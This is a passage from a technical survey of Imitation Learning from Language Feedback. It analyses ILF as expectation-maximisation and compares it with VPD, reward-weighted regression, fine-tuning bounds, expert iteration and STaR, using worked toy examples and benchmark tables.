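The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, F(π, q). It is less than the left-hand side by exactly KL(q‖posterior), where the posterior is now the current policy's distribution over answers, given that the answer is good.

Expectation-maximisation, or EM, is a classical algorithm that raises this bound in two alternating steps.

1. In the E-step, hold the policy fixed and choose the q that maximises F. The best choice is the posterior, which closes the gap completely.
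2. In the M-step, hold q fixed and choose the policy that maximises F. Only the term Σ q(y|x) log π(y|x) depends on the policy, so this step is ordinary fine-tuning on samples from q, the same loss that the forward-KL derivation reaches.

With an exact E-step, a round of EM can't reduce the success probability. The E-step makes F equal to the logarithm of the current success probability. The M-step then raises F or leaves it unchanged, and the logarithm of the new success probability is at least as high as the new F. In the example, the exact E-step gives the distribution 0.18, 0.29, 0.40 and 0.13, and a policy that learns it perfectly succeeds with probability 0.66.

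Such a round involves no critiques at all. One could carry it out by sampling answers from the policy and weighting them by reward.

### Where the guarantee is lost

ILF sets q to the effective target, which is the chain's output weighted by reward. Scheurer and colleagues present this choice as the E-step, but it doesn't generally maximise F, because the bound is for answers the policy writes directly from the prompt, whereas the chain produces answers by way of a draft and a critique. Even if the judge's score for an answer doesn't depend on the draft or critique, the effective target maximises F only when the chain, before weighting, produces answers in the same proportions as the policy. In that case the critiques would make no difference on average.

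If q differs from the exact posterior, F is still below the logarithm of the current success probability after the E-step. The M-step can then raise F while lowering the success probability. For example, suppose a bad refiner produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the policy learns this distribution exactly. F rises from −1.54 to −1.50, but the logarithm of the success probability drops from −0.97 to −1.23.

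The next table gives the success probability of a policy that has learned each distribution perfectly. The good refiner is the chain from the previous section.

| What the policy learns | A | B | C | D | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own first attempts (no change) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| The exact posterior, without critiques | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Good refiner, no selection | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
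| Good refiner, weighted by reward | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Bad refiner, no selection | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Bad refiner, weighted by reward | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

The good refiner also departs from the posterior, so EM gives no guarantee for it, but it does better than the exact E-step. Critiques can help or do harm by making the refiner depart from the posterior.

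Weighting by an accurate reward never makes the refiner's output worse on average, and here it raises the bad refiner from 0.29 to 0.52. That is better than the original policy but worse than the 0.66 available from weighting the policy's own answers, so with this refiner the critiques would cost money and produce a worse policy than using none. An even weaker refiner, with probabilities 0.80, 0.18, 0.015 and 0.005, reaches only 0.30 after weighting, and training on its output would make the policy worse.

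An empirical condition replaces the theorem. The selected refinements must be better, on average, than the policy's first attempts. Scheurer and colleagues argue informally that this will hold because the first attempt is already decent, the critique is informative, the refiner uses it, and the judge favours improvements. Each of these is an assumption about particular people and models that can be checked before training. In the paper's own check, human evaluators preferred the selected refinement to the first attempt 69% of the time. A win rate doesn't measure the size of gains and losses, so a few large losses could outweigh many small gains, but the result is reasonable support for the condition on that task.

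Based on the table, an experimenter could run a harder test on the same kind of data by comparing selected refinements with first attempts that the same judge selected from an equally large batch. Only the refinements' margin over those first attempts would show what the critiques contributed. With either test, the experimenter also assumes that the policy can learn to write the refinements from the prompt alone.

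### In what sense is a critique evidence?

Scheurer and colleagues describe ILF as updating a language model on the evidence that language feedback provides. In their formulas, however, the model conditions on the variable "good", whose probability comes from the judge. The critique guides the refiner and forms part of the question put to the judge, but it does not appear in the stated target distribution. Two annotators who criticised the same draft differently would therefore change the training data without changing the distribution that training is meant to approximate. In this scheme, a critique serves more as guidance on where to search than as evidence that changes what one should conclude.

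One could instead treat the refiner as performing the Bayesian update. The prior is then what it would write without the critique, and the posterior is what it writes with the critique. A coherent Bayesian reasoner's posteriors, averaged over all the critiques it anticipates, equal its prior. So if a model wrote its own critiques and updated on them coherently, critiquing and refining would reproduce the original policy, and any improvement would have to come from the judge. A human's critiques can themselves improve the policy because the human knows things the model would not have predicted.

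Actual models aren't coherent in this way. When Scheurer and colleagues asked their model to improve summaries without showing it a critique, evaluators still preferred the results to the first attempts 59% of the time. When the model saw the critique, evaluators preferred a randomly chosen refinement 64% of the time. Much of the benefit therefore came from asking the model to try again. ILF trains on the whole difference between draft and refinement, including changes the critique didn't cause.

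Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, try to isolate the critique's effect. They use one copy of a model as the teacher and train another, the student policy. At each position in an answer, they compute the teacher's probability for every possible next token twice, once without the critique (the prior) and once with it (the posterior). They then give each token a score between −1 and 1. The score is the change in probability, divided by the largest possible increase if the probability rose and by the prior probability if it fell.

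Moeini and colleagues prefer this score to the more common logarithm of the ratio, which exaggerates small changes to unlikely tokens. Suppose a critique raises the probability of the right token from 95% to 98% and that of a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%. The log-ratio is 0.03 for the right token and 0.18 for the wrong one, while their scores are 0.6 and 0.002. In a small synthetic task built on these numbers, training with the log-ratio could teach the student to prefer the wrong token.

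The target is the student's distribution multiplied by exp(score/τ) and renormalised. This has the product form of Bayes' rule, with the current student as the prior and the critique as the evidence. If a critique leaves the teacher's predictions unchanged, the target equals the student's distribution and there is nothing to learn at that position. In ILF, however, a vacuous critique still produces a refinement, which can still enter the training data.

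In one test, the student had to learn 20 fictional facts that appeared only in the judge's written feedback. Its accuracy on the training questions rose from 3% to 98%. SDPO, an earlier method that copies the teacher's predictions directly, reached 61%. On new questions, the gain over SDPO was 14 points in chemistry and 12 in physics, but the confidence intervals overlapped in biology, materials science and tool use. Unlike SDPO, the full method also trains on answers that the teacher writes, so the benchmark results can't be attributed to the evidence score alone.

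### What the Bayesian view is good for

Korbak and colleagues' main practical argument is that the Bayesian view separates modelling from inference. Modelling defines a distribution that describes what people want from the model, and inference obtains samples from that distribution. A failure can then come from a bad target or from a bad approximation to a good one. Under this view, fine-tuning and methods applied when the model is in use, such as discarding offensive answers and sampling again, are both ways of drawing from a posterior.

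The distinction helps in diagnosing ILF. Drawing more refinements won't fix a judge that rewards obedience to a mistaken critique, because that is a modelling failure. If the chain hardly ever produces D, the failure is in inference, and a better reward won't fix it. But ILF doesn't fully separate modelling from inference. Replacing the refiner, for instance, changes the effective target as well as the sampling.

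Korbak adds that a prior made from human text helps guard against a wrong reward function. Nobody can be certain of having the right one, and a capable model may find unexpected ways to score well on a wrong one. The prior restrains such a model because human text carries a good deal of implicit information about what people value. ILF provides this restraint only indirectly, since its refiner is a language model and rarely strays far from human-like text. Korbak also sees alignment as a series of updates in which the posterior from one stage serves as the prior for the next.

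Readers of the blog post disagreed about whether staying close to the pretrained model is valuable in itself. One commenter called it "more of a hack" and argued that a model should usually converge on the single output that looks best, and that anyone who wants ten different answers should put diversity into the reward. Another replied that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, and that staying near existing data protects against optimising bad feedback. ILF as originally run is closer to the first commenter's position, although its stated aim of diverse answers is closer to Korbak's.

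Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why the average reward in some experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and that it gives little help in choosing training settings.

### Training the teacher in the E-step

If the weak point is a refiner that nobody has checked against the reward, an obvious response is to train the refiner. Yang Li and three co-authors at Salesforce do this in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*. Their method, VPD, uses the same network as the teacher, q(y|x, f), when the critique f is in the prompt, and as the student, π(y|x), when it is not.

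The E-step trains the teacher to maximise

(average reward under q) − τ KL(q‖π_ref),

which has the same form as penalised reinforcement learning and therefore pulls the teacher towards a posterior. The reference model, π_ref, acts as the prior, and Li and colleagues set it to the current student instead of the original model. When they kept it fixed, scores fell and training became unstable. The moving prior has a price in Bayesian terms, because each exact round would multiply in the reward again, and the original model would count for less and less.

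Optimising this objective directly would require the teacher to search for good answers itself. VPD reuses the student's attempts instead. For each attempt y and its critique f, it computes

τ log [q(y|x, f) / π(y|x)],

which is positive if reading the critique makes the attempt look more probable. Training pushes this number up for attempts that a verifier marked correct and down for those it marked wrong. The usual preference methods compare two answers to an identical prompt, but here every attempt comes with its own critique, so no such pairs exist and the loss treats each attempt separately.

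The M-step then minimises KL(student‖teacher) at each token of the student's own attempts. The teacher in VPD only supplies probabilities for the text the student has generated, whereas the refiner in ILF generates new answers for the policy to copy.

This doesn't restore the guarantee. In classical EM, the M-step minimises the forward divergence, KL(q‖π), whereas VPD minimises the reverse. The two have the same solution if the student can match the teacher exactly. Otherwise, bringing the student closer to the teacher may not raise the bound. Li and colleagues' decomposition shows that the student's divergence from the posterior equals its divergence from the teacher, which VPD's M-step minimises, plus a correction for the teacher's errors on answers the student writes. The E-step is meant to reduce those errors but measures them on answers the teacher would write. VPD does, however, let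 the verifier's verdicts correct a teacher that misreads critiques.

On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, VPD raised the pass rate of the Qwen3-8B model from 28.1% to 49.6%. SDPO, which leaves the teacher untrained, reached 47.3%, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several attempts at one prompt, reached 45.6%. The feedback on these problems consisted of error messages and failed tests. On the science questions of SciKnowEval, the feedback was usually another, correct attempt at the same question.

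| Model (average over four SciKnowEval subjects, %) | Before | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.6 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 | 77.2 |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 27.7 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 70.8 |

When the models instead wrote critiques of their own failed attempts, VPD again beat SDPO, averaging 72.0% with the smallest model and 78.1% with Qwen3-8B. These critiques are closer to what ILF uses. VPD's extra teacher training made runs 30% to 55% longer than SDPO's. Qwen3-1.7B scored higher with one teacher update for every five student updates (74.3%) than with one for every student update (70.2%).

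Plain reinforcement learning still did better in two settings. When Li and colleagues trained on hard mathematics problems, SDPO collapsed, and VPD collapsed later but stayed behind GRPO, which reached 83.8% on the Math500 benchmark. The same happened with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that such a model can't understand the feedback in its prompt, so the teacher's probabilities are corrupt from the start. The empirical condition would then fail, since reading the critique wouldn't improve the answers. For mathematics, they conjecture that following an imprecise teacher token by token keeps the student from exploring, and that flawed guidance reinforces wrong steps. They didn't test either explanation separately.

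The form of the critique may matter as much as the training of the teacher. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the teacher a critique, written by a separate frozen model, that followed the student's reasoning step by step. Training the student to match this teacher scored 16 points higher than GRPO and 5 points higher than the same procedure with a reference solution in place of the critique. Looking at individual tokens, they found that the critique changed the training signal only where the reasoning had gone wrong.

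## How does it compare with reward-weighted regression?

Reward-weighted regression (Dayan and Hinton, 1997; Peters and Schaal, 2007) is a reinforcement learning method that improves a policy through supervised training. The policy produces a batch of answers, each answer gets a weight that grows with its reward, and the next policy learns to imitate the weighted batch. ILF makes nearly the same update, except that a refiner supplies the answers and only the best-scored one gets any weight.

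### Weighting the policy's own answers

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, write one round of the older method as choosing the policy π that maximises the average of

exp(R(x, y)/τ) × log π(y|x)

over answers y sampled from the current policy. (They write the temperature as β.) The new policy then produces the next batch.

Reward-weighted regression amounts to EM with an exact E-step and no critiques. In the four-answer example, one round at τ = 1, with enough samples, gives A, B, C and D their posterior probabilities of 0.18, 0.29, 0.40 and 0.13. A second round gives 0.04, 0.16, 0.60 and 0.20. Each round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R/τ) and renormalizes, so k rounds have the same effect as one round at temperature τ/k. C stays three times as probable as D because they have the same reward.

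Reward-weighted regression doesn't need ILF's assumption that q is constant, because its intended target is already the sampling distribution multiplied by the exponentiated reward.

Peng and colleagues changed the weight to exp((R − V)/τ), where the baseline V is the sampling policy's expected reward in that situation and R − V is called the advantage. They worked with simulated bodies, such as a humanoid performing a spin kick, but the idea carries over to prompts. Suppose every answer to one prompt scores nine points more than every answer to another. Without a baseline, examples from the first prompt have about 8,100 times the weight at τ = 1, and the second prompt hardly affects training. With the baseline, the two prompts count equally. The baseline scales all the weights for a prompt by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ideal distribution for that prompt. In Peng and colleagues'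 experiments, adding the baseline improved results considerably.

Their derivation also gives the temperature a concrete meaning. They look for the policy that improves most on the sampling policy μ while KL(π‖μ) stays under a limit. The solution is

μ(y|x) exp((R − V)/τ) / Z(x),

with τ as the price of moving away from μ. Fitting the policy to this solution in the forward KL direction gives the weighted regression. The method keeps answers from earlier policies and reuses them, so μ is a mixture of old policies. It also caps the weights, because an occasional very large one can wreck an update.

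### Replacing the sampler with a refiner

For single answers to fixed prompts, this derivation does not require μ to be an earlier version of the policy. If μ is the chain of attempt, critique and refinement, the solution is ILF's effective target. ILF at a moderate temperature would therefore push the policy towards high reward while keeping it close to what the refiner writes, whereas penalised reinforcement learning keeps it close to the pretrained model.

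| | Reward-weighted regression | Advantage-weighted regression | ILF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | Current policy | Current and earlier policies | Refiner, with the attempt and critique in view |
| Weight | exp(R/τ) | exp((R − V)/τ), capped | 1 for the best-scored refinement, 0 for the rest |
| Balance between prompts | None | Baseline V | Weights add up to 1 for each prompt |
| Rounds | Many | Many | One in the main experiments |

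The refiner matters most when the policy rarely succeeds. In the example, a set of five answers from the policy includes a C or a D 67% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a set of five refinements. In the code experiments, Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which none of 30 attempts had worked. Each of those attempts would have had a reward of 0 and a weight of exp(0) = 1, so reward-weighted regression would have trained the model to keep writing what it already wrote.

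On the other hand, the policy learns the refiner's tendencies. At a low temperature, reward-weighted regression would give C a probability of 0.75 and D 0.25, which is the policy's own ratio. ILF's effective target gives them 0.93 and 0.07.

### A lower bound on expected reward

Imitating rewarded answers sounds like a weaker aim than maximising reward, but the two are connected by an inequality. For any positive number u,

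u ≥ 1 + log u,

with equality only at u = 1. Let μ again be the distribution that produced the samples, and let u be π(y|x)/μ(y|x), the factor by which the policy has changed an answer's probability. The policy's expected reward is

Σ π(y|x) R(x, y) = Σ μ(y|x) × u × R(x, y).

If no reward is negative, replacing u with 1 + log u can only make the sum smaller. Therefore

expected reward ≥ Σ μ(y|x) R(x, y) log π(y|x) + constant,

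where the constant doesn't depend on π. The first term on the right is the fine-tuning objective with each sample weighted by its reward. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, prove the bound in this form. When rewards are 0 or 1, failed samples drop out and only ordinary fine-tuning on the successes remains. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use this case to explain why fine-tuning on filtered data works as well as it does, and they credit the bound to the earlier literature on reward-weighted regression.

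Reward-weighted regression can refer to weighting by R, as in this bound, or by exp(R/τ), as in Peng and colleagues' version. We can replace R with exp(R/τ) throughout the bound, but the guarantee then applies to the average of exp(R/τ), which a policy can raise while its average reward falls. For example, at τ = 0.25, a policy that earns 2 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise has an average exp(R/τ) of about 299, compared with about 55 for a policy that always earns 1, even though its average reward is only 0.2.

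The bound is exact when the policy equals μ and loosens as the policy moves away from μ. Suppose a model writes a working program 10% of the time, receives a reward of 1 for a working program and 0 otherwise, and trains on its own successes.

| Policy's actual success rate | u for working programs | Success rate the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.26 |
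| 1.00 | 10 | 0.33 |

The bound's looseness does no harm here, because the policy that maximises the bound also succeeds every time. It does matter when rewarded samples differ in quality. Qin and Springenberg use a toy problem with two levers, where the left one succeeds half the time and the right one always does. If the training data come from someone who pulls each lever equally often, two-thirds of the successes come from the right lever. A policy that imitates those successes pulls right two-thirds of the time and succeeds 83% of the time, and more training on the same data won't improve it. Reinforcement learning would keep improving the policy until it always pulled right.

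Qin and Springenberg describe the bound as loosening throughout training, which is based on the assumption that the policy starts out equal to μ. In ILF, μ is the refinement chain, so the policy starts out different from it. In the four-answer example, the policy's expected reward is 0.70 at the start, but the bound computed from refinements is −0.23. The bound first tightens as fine-tuning moves the policy towards the refiner, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement over the original policy until it passes 0.70. Its highest value is 1.82, compared with 1.23 for a bound computed from the policy's own answers. A good refiner can therefore support a stronger guarantee by the end of training.

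The bound also gives a reason not to keep only the best-scored sample. Mukherjee and colleagues object that doing so uses the reward as a threshold and discards how good each answer was. When they trained models to ask clarifying questions, weighting whole conversations by reward did better than fine-tuning on the highest-scoring ones. Qin and Springenberg likewise recommend sampling training examples in proportion to their quality when scores are available.

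### Attempts to tighten the bound

Qin and Springenberg's own method, iw-SFT, reweights a fixed set of successful samples as training proceeds. Each sample's weight is its probability under a slightly outdated copy of the policy, divided by its probability under μ. In the lever problem, the policy that pulls right two-thirds of the time would give successes from the right lever twice the weight of successes from the left. Training with these weights would make it pull right 80% of the time, and updating the weights again would raise that to 89%, without any new data. The bound becomes exact as the outdated copy approaches the current policy, but the weights become more erratic, so Qin and Springenberg clip them. Their model reached 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

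Applying this to ILF would require the probability of a refinement under the whole chain, which nobody can compute. When μ has no usable formula, Qin and Springenberg train a model on the unfiltered dataset and use its probabilities instead. An ILF experimenter could do the same with all the refinements, including the rejected ones.

Another proposal comes from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which compares the gradients of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, meaning the directions in which they change the model's parameters. Fine-tuning on a stored answer is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π(y|x) for that answer and 0 for all others, where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives the answer. If that probability is 0.01, the reward is 100, and if it is 0.0001, the reward is 10,000. The paper's method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels this factor by multiplying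 each token's loss by the model's probability for that token.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that DFT tightens the lower bound at first. But it favours examples that are already likely under the policy, and training on them makes them more likely, so training concentrates on fewer examples over time and the policy drifts. Their method, ASFT, limits this drift with the kind of penalty that SuperHF uses, proportional to KL(π0‖π).

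| Training | Medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 examples | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with the KL penalty | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 30.5 |

The figures are average accuracies in per cent. The penalty did not help ordinary fine-tuning, so ASFT's gains came from combining the penalty with the reweighting. With 30,000 mathematics examples, ASFT scored slightly below DFT (27.2 against 27.7). Zhu and colleagues take the methods' ranking as support for the bound argument, but they used accuracy as a proxy for the bound's tightness. DFT's poor medical scores also show that a method can start with a tighter bound and still produce a worse model.

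DFT's reweighting has a drawback for ILF because it gives the least weight to answers the policy would hardly ever have produced. A critique is most useful when it leads to such an answer. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern across subjects. DFT helped in mathematics, where the base model already had a good deal of relevant knowledge, and hurt in medicine, where the model had more to learn.

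### One formula for training on refinements

Song and colleagues put several ways of learning from refinements into a single formula. The policy acts as its own refiner, and training changes its response to the original prompt in the direction of the average of

w(y) × A(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x),

where ∇log π(y|x) is the change in parameters that most increases the log-probability of y. The score A says how strongly to encourage the refinement, or to discourage it if A is negative. The weight w corrects for the fact that the policy wrote y with help.

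| Variant | Weight w | Score A | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact importance weighting | Probability of y without the critique, divided by its probability with it | Reward minus a baseline | None | Enormous for long answers |
| Clipped weighting | The same ratio, kept between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | Reward minus a baseline | Depends on ε | Limited |
| Advantage weighting | 1 | Reward minus a baseline | Larger | Low |
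| Rejection sampling (the ILF pattern) | 1 | 1 if correct, 0 if not | Larger | None from weights, but no baseline to reduce the rest |

Bias here means that the average update differs from the one that would most quickly raise the reward of unaided first answers. Variance means that updates vary depending on which samples they are computed from.

The exact weight for a refinement of T tokens is w = r1 × r2 × … × rT, where each r is a token's probability without the draft and critique divided by its probability with them. Because the ratios multiply, small differences compound. On AIME 2024 problems, Song and colleagues measured an average difference in log-probability of 0.13 per token and 142 per answer, so the two probabilities for a whole answer differ by a factor of about 10^62. A typical refinement is more likely with the critique than without it, so its weight is practically zero. The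 average therefore depends on rare samples with enormous weights, which a real batch never contains.

Clipping keeps the weights in range, and in practice Song and colleagues apply it to individual tokens. They describe the token-level version as a first-order approximation to the full product. That approximation is accurate only when the log-ratios have a small sum, and a sum of 142 is much too large.

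Dropping the weights also lets the critique change what the policy learns on average. In the four-answer example, the exact weight for C is 0.15/0.65, or 0.23, because the chain writes C much more often than the unaided policy does. The weight for A is 5. Exact weighting cancels the refiner's preference for C, so the average update is the same as if the policy had learned from its own unaided answers. A critique could then make the estimate more or less noisy, but it couldn't change the average direction of learning. With w = 1, refinements pull the policy towards what the refiner writes. This pull is a bias, which Song and colleagues call mild compared with the variance that dropping the weights avoids.

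Song and colleagues weight each answer by its advantage, so a negative advantage makes the answer less likely. Peng and colleagues instead use exp(advantage/τ), which is always positive, so the policy still imitates an answer with an advantage of −0.25, giving it a weight of 0.78 at τ = 1. The lower bound requires non-negative rewards, so it does not apply to Song and colleagues' weighting. Mukherjee and colleagues also lost the strict bound when they standardised rewards around the mean, but doing so reduced variance and often trained better policies.

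### Choosing a baseline

GRPO bases each answer's advantage on how far its reward is above or below the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If the group consists of refinements, that average is the refinements' own. When all eight refinements in a group are correct and each earns a reward of 1, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group, even if its unaided answers are usually wrong.

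When rewards are pass-or-fail and each refinement succeeds with probability p, a group of N refinements gives no signal if all succeed or all fail, which happens with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N. The policy therefore learns less as better critiques push p towards 1. For groups of eight, the size Song and colleagues used, the probability of no signal is under 1% at p = 0.5, but 66% at p = 0.95 and 92% at p = 0.99.

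Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts instead. If two of eight first attempts succeed, the baseline is 0.25, so a correct refinement has an advantage of 0.75 and an incorrect one has an advantage of −0.25. The advantage of a correct refinement falls to zero only when the policy gets every first attempt right.

With exact importance weights, both baselines would give the right gradient on average, apart from a harmless factor of 7/8 when the baseline is the refinements' own average. Once w is set to 1, the choice of baseline changes what the policy learns. With the first attempts' average as the baseline, an update moves the policy toward a refinement only if its reward is above that average. Every update therefore applies the condition that replaced the EM guarantee, that refinements should be better than what the policy writes unaided.

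One could also compare each refinement with its own first attempt. Song and colleagues argue that this is noisier because it uses one first attempt instead of an average over eight. It also gives no weight to a correct refinement when its first attempt was correct too, although the policy may fail on other attempts at the same prompt.

### The experiments

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B. On the reasoning and mathematics tasks, the critic read the problem and Llama's attempt, wrote up to 200 words of advice, and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. At test time, Llama had one attempt at each problem and received no critique.

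Their self-distillation method uses w = 1 and the first-attempt baseline. It also includes ordinary reinforcement learning on both turns, so its scores don't come from imitating refinements alone. A second method, feedback modelling, combines the same reinforcement learning with training the policy to predict the critique. It never trains the unaided policy on refinements.

| Task | Before | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
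|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| LitBench stories (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

In Knights and Knaves, the model works out which of five islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. Self-distillation more than doubled GRPO's accuracy there and on Shortest Path. With 200 test problems per puzzle, differences that large are convincing, but the small difference between two-turn GRPO and self-distillation on Binary Matrix is not. Two-turn reinforcement learning generally did little for first answers, but on Binary Matrix it raised their accuracy from 0.125 to 0.950. The gains in mathematics were much smaller.

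The Shortest Path task shows what a critique can add. The model has to find a route through a grid or report that none exists, and under one-turn GRPO it got stuck answering "infeasible" to everything. In one example, the critic pointed out that a particular downward move was open, and the model then found the route. From a reward of 0, it could have learned only that "infeasible" was wrong. To test whether the wording of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced them with a bare statement of whether the previous answer was correct, and self-distillation did clearly worse.

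Feedback modelling beat self-distillation on all the puzzles and on MATH500, while self-distillation did better on creative writing. Copying the refinement was therefore not the best way to train a policy from critiques on these reasoning tasks.

Song and colleagues tested the design choices separately on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Importance weights made training unstable under both forms of clipping they tried. Without the weights, the first-attempt baseline worked better than using the refinements' own average as the baseline. Rejection sampling did worse than both versions with a baseline.

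These results support leaving out the importance weights in ILF, whether or not the constant-q assumption used to justify doing so holds. But they are evidence against discarding failed refinements, which ILF did with about four in five refinements in the code experiments. Adding them with negative weights would be risky in a single round of fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, however, because the loss for a negatively weighted answer keeps falling as its probability approaches zero, so training has no natural stopping point. Song and colleagues instead draw new samples at every step, so an answer soon drops out of the training data once the policy stops producing it.

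The comparison with ILF is also inexact. The ILF experiments used human critiques and a single round of fine-tuning, whereas the rejection-sampling version used a language model as the critic and added imitation of correct refinements to ongoing reinforcement learning.

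## How does it relate to expert iteration, filtered behaviour cloning and self-taught reasoning?

ILF belongs to a family of methods that train a policy on selected answers. The methods differ in their proposal (what writes the candidate answers, and what information it has), in the filter that selects among the candidates, and in the model the next round starts from. In most of these methods, the policy writes its own candidates. In ILF, a refiner with a critique in its prompt writes them, so the training data can include answers that the policy would almost never have written.

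### Filtered behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is supervised imitation of recorded behaviour. The filtered version discards a policy's failed attempts and trains the policy to imitate the rest. Robotics researchers use it as a baseline. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), for example, a robot policy attempts each simulated task 30 times and then trains on the attempts that a success detector marked as successful. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a version with several rounds that keeps a few expert demonstrations in the training data throughout.

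For language models, the same procedure is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). The policy generates many solutions to a mathematics problem, a program compares their final answers with the known one, and the policy trains on the solutions whose answers match.

Let pass(y) again be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let π_old be the policy at the start of the round. Filtered behaviour cloning maximises the average of

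pass(y) × log π(y|x)

over answers y sampled from π_old. Its gradient is the average of pass(y) × ∇log π(y|x). For a single prompt, the policy that fits the data best is

π_old(y|x) pass(y) / p(x),

where p(x) is the old policy's success rate on that prompt. This is the effective target from ILF's code experiments, with the policy in the refiner's place. It is also an exact posterior, so the EM guarantee that ILF gives up does hold here, provided that there are enough samples.

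### Tree search as the proposer

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. In this method, the apprentice is a neural network that suggests a move immediately, and the expert is a tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations before choosing a move. The network learns to predict the expert's choices and then guides the next round of searches, which makes the expert stronger too.

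The search in expert iteration plays the same role as the critique-guided refiner in ILF. It starts from what the policy would have done and uses extra computation to find something better. The policy then learns to produce the improved result without the search.

There is no pass-or-fail filter, since every position the expert examines gives a training example. Anthony and colleagues compared two losses. For a position s, let n(s) be the number of simulations, n(s,a) the number that tried move a, and a* the move tried most often. The losses are

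−log π(a*|s)

and

−Σ [n(s,a)/n(s)] log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over moves. Training follows ∇log π(a*|s) in the first case and the same weighted sum of ∇log π(a|s) in the second. The first loss keeps only the winner, as ILF does when τ goes to 0. The second keeps the spread of the search. The two networks predicted the expert's move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on the spread was stronger by about 50 Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. Anthony and colleagues explain that the second loss penalises confusion between two moves of similar strength less than a serious mistake. Hex is a long way from summarising Reddit posts, but the result is a reason to doubt that one refinement per prompt is the best use of a batch.

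Guiding the search also improved play far more than enlarging it. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against an unguided one. Guidance doubled the time per search, but doubling the simulations of the unguided search raised its win rate only to 56%.

In each round, the expert's strength limits how good the new apprentice can become. The corresponding condition in ILF is that selected refinements must be better than first attempts. The developers of AlphaGo Zero, who arrived at the same algorithm independently, enforced such a condition directly by adopting a new expert only after it had beaten the current one. Anthony and colleagues found this check unnecessary in Hex. Skipping it would be riskier in ILF, because a tree search applies the exact rules of the game, whereas a critic can be wrong.

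### Showing the model the answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought this kind of loop to written reasoning with the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning before each final answer. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next batch of reasoning.

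If y now stands for the reasoning together with the final answer, the objective is the sum of the success rates p(x) over all questions. The gradient for one question is

∇p(x) = average of pass(y) × ∇log π(y|x),

with y sampled from the current policy. This is the ordinary policy gradient for a reward of 0 or 1, and it matches filtered behaviour cloning at the start of a round. STaR only approximates it, because it takes many training steps on the same batch and writes a single answer per question by always choosing the most probable next token.

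A question that the model gets wrong contributes no training data, so the loop stops making progress once the model solves no new questions. Zelikman and colleagues address this with rationalization, in which they show the model the correct answer, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and store the result as if the model had written it without the hint. For example, in a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model has to explain why.

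Among these methods, rationalization is the most similar to critique-guided refinement. In both, the model tries again after a failed attempt with more information in the prompt, and the stored example omits that information. Zelikman and colleagues suggest describing the model that is given a hint in rationalization as a proposal distribution.

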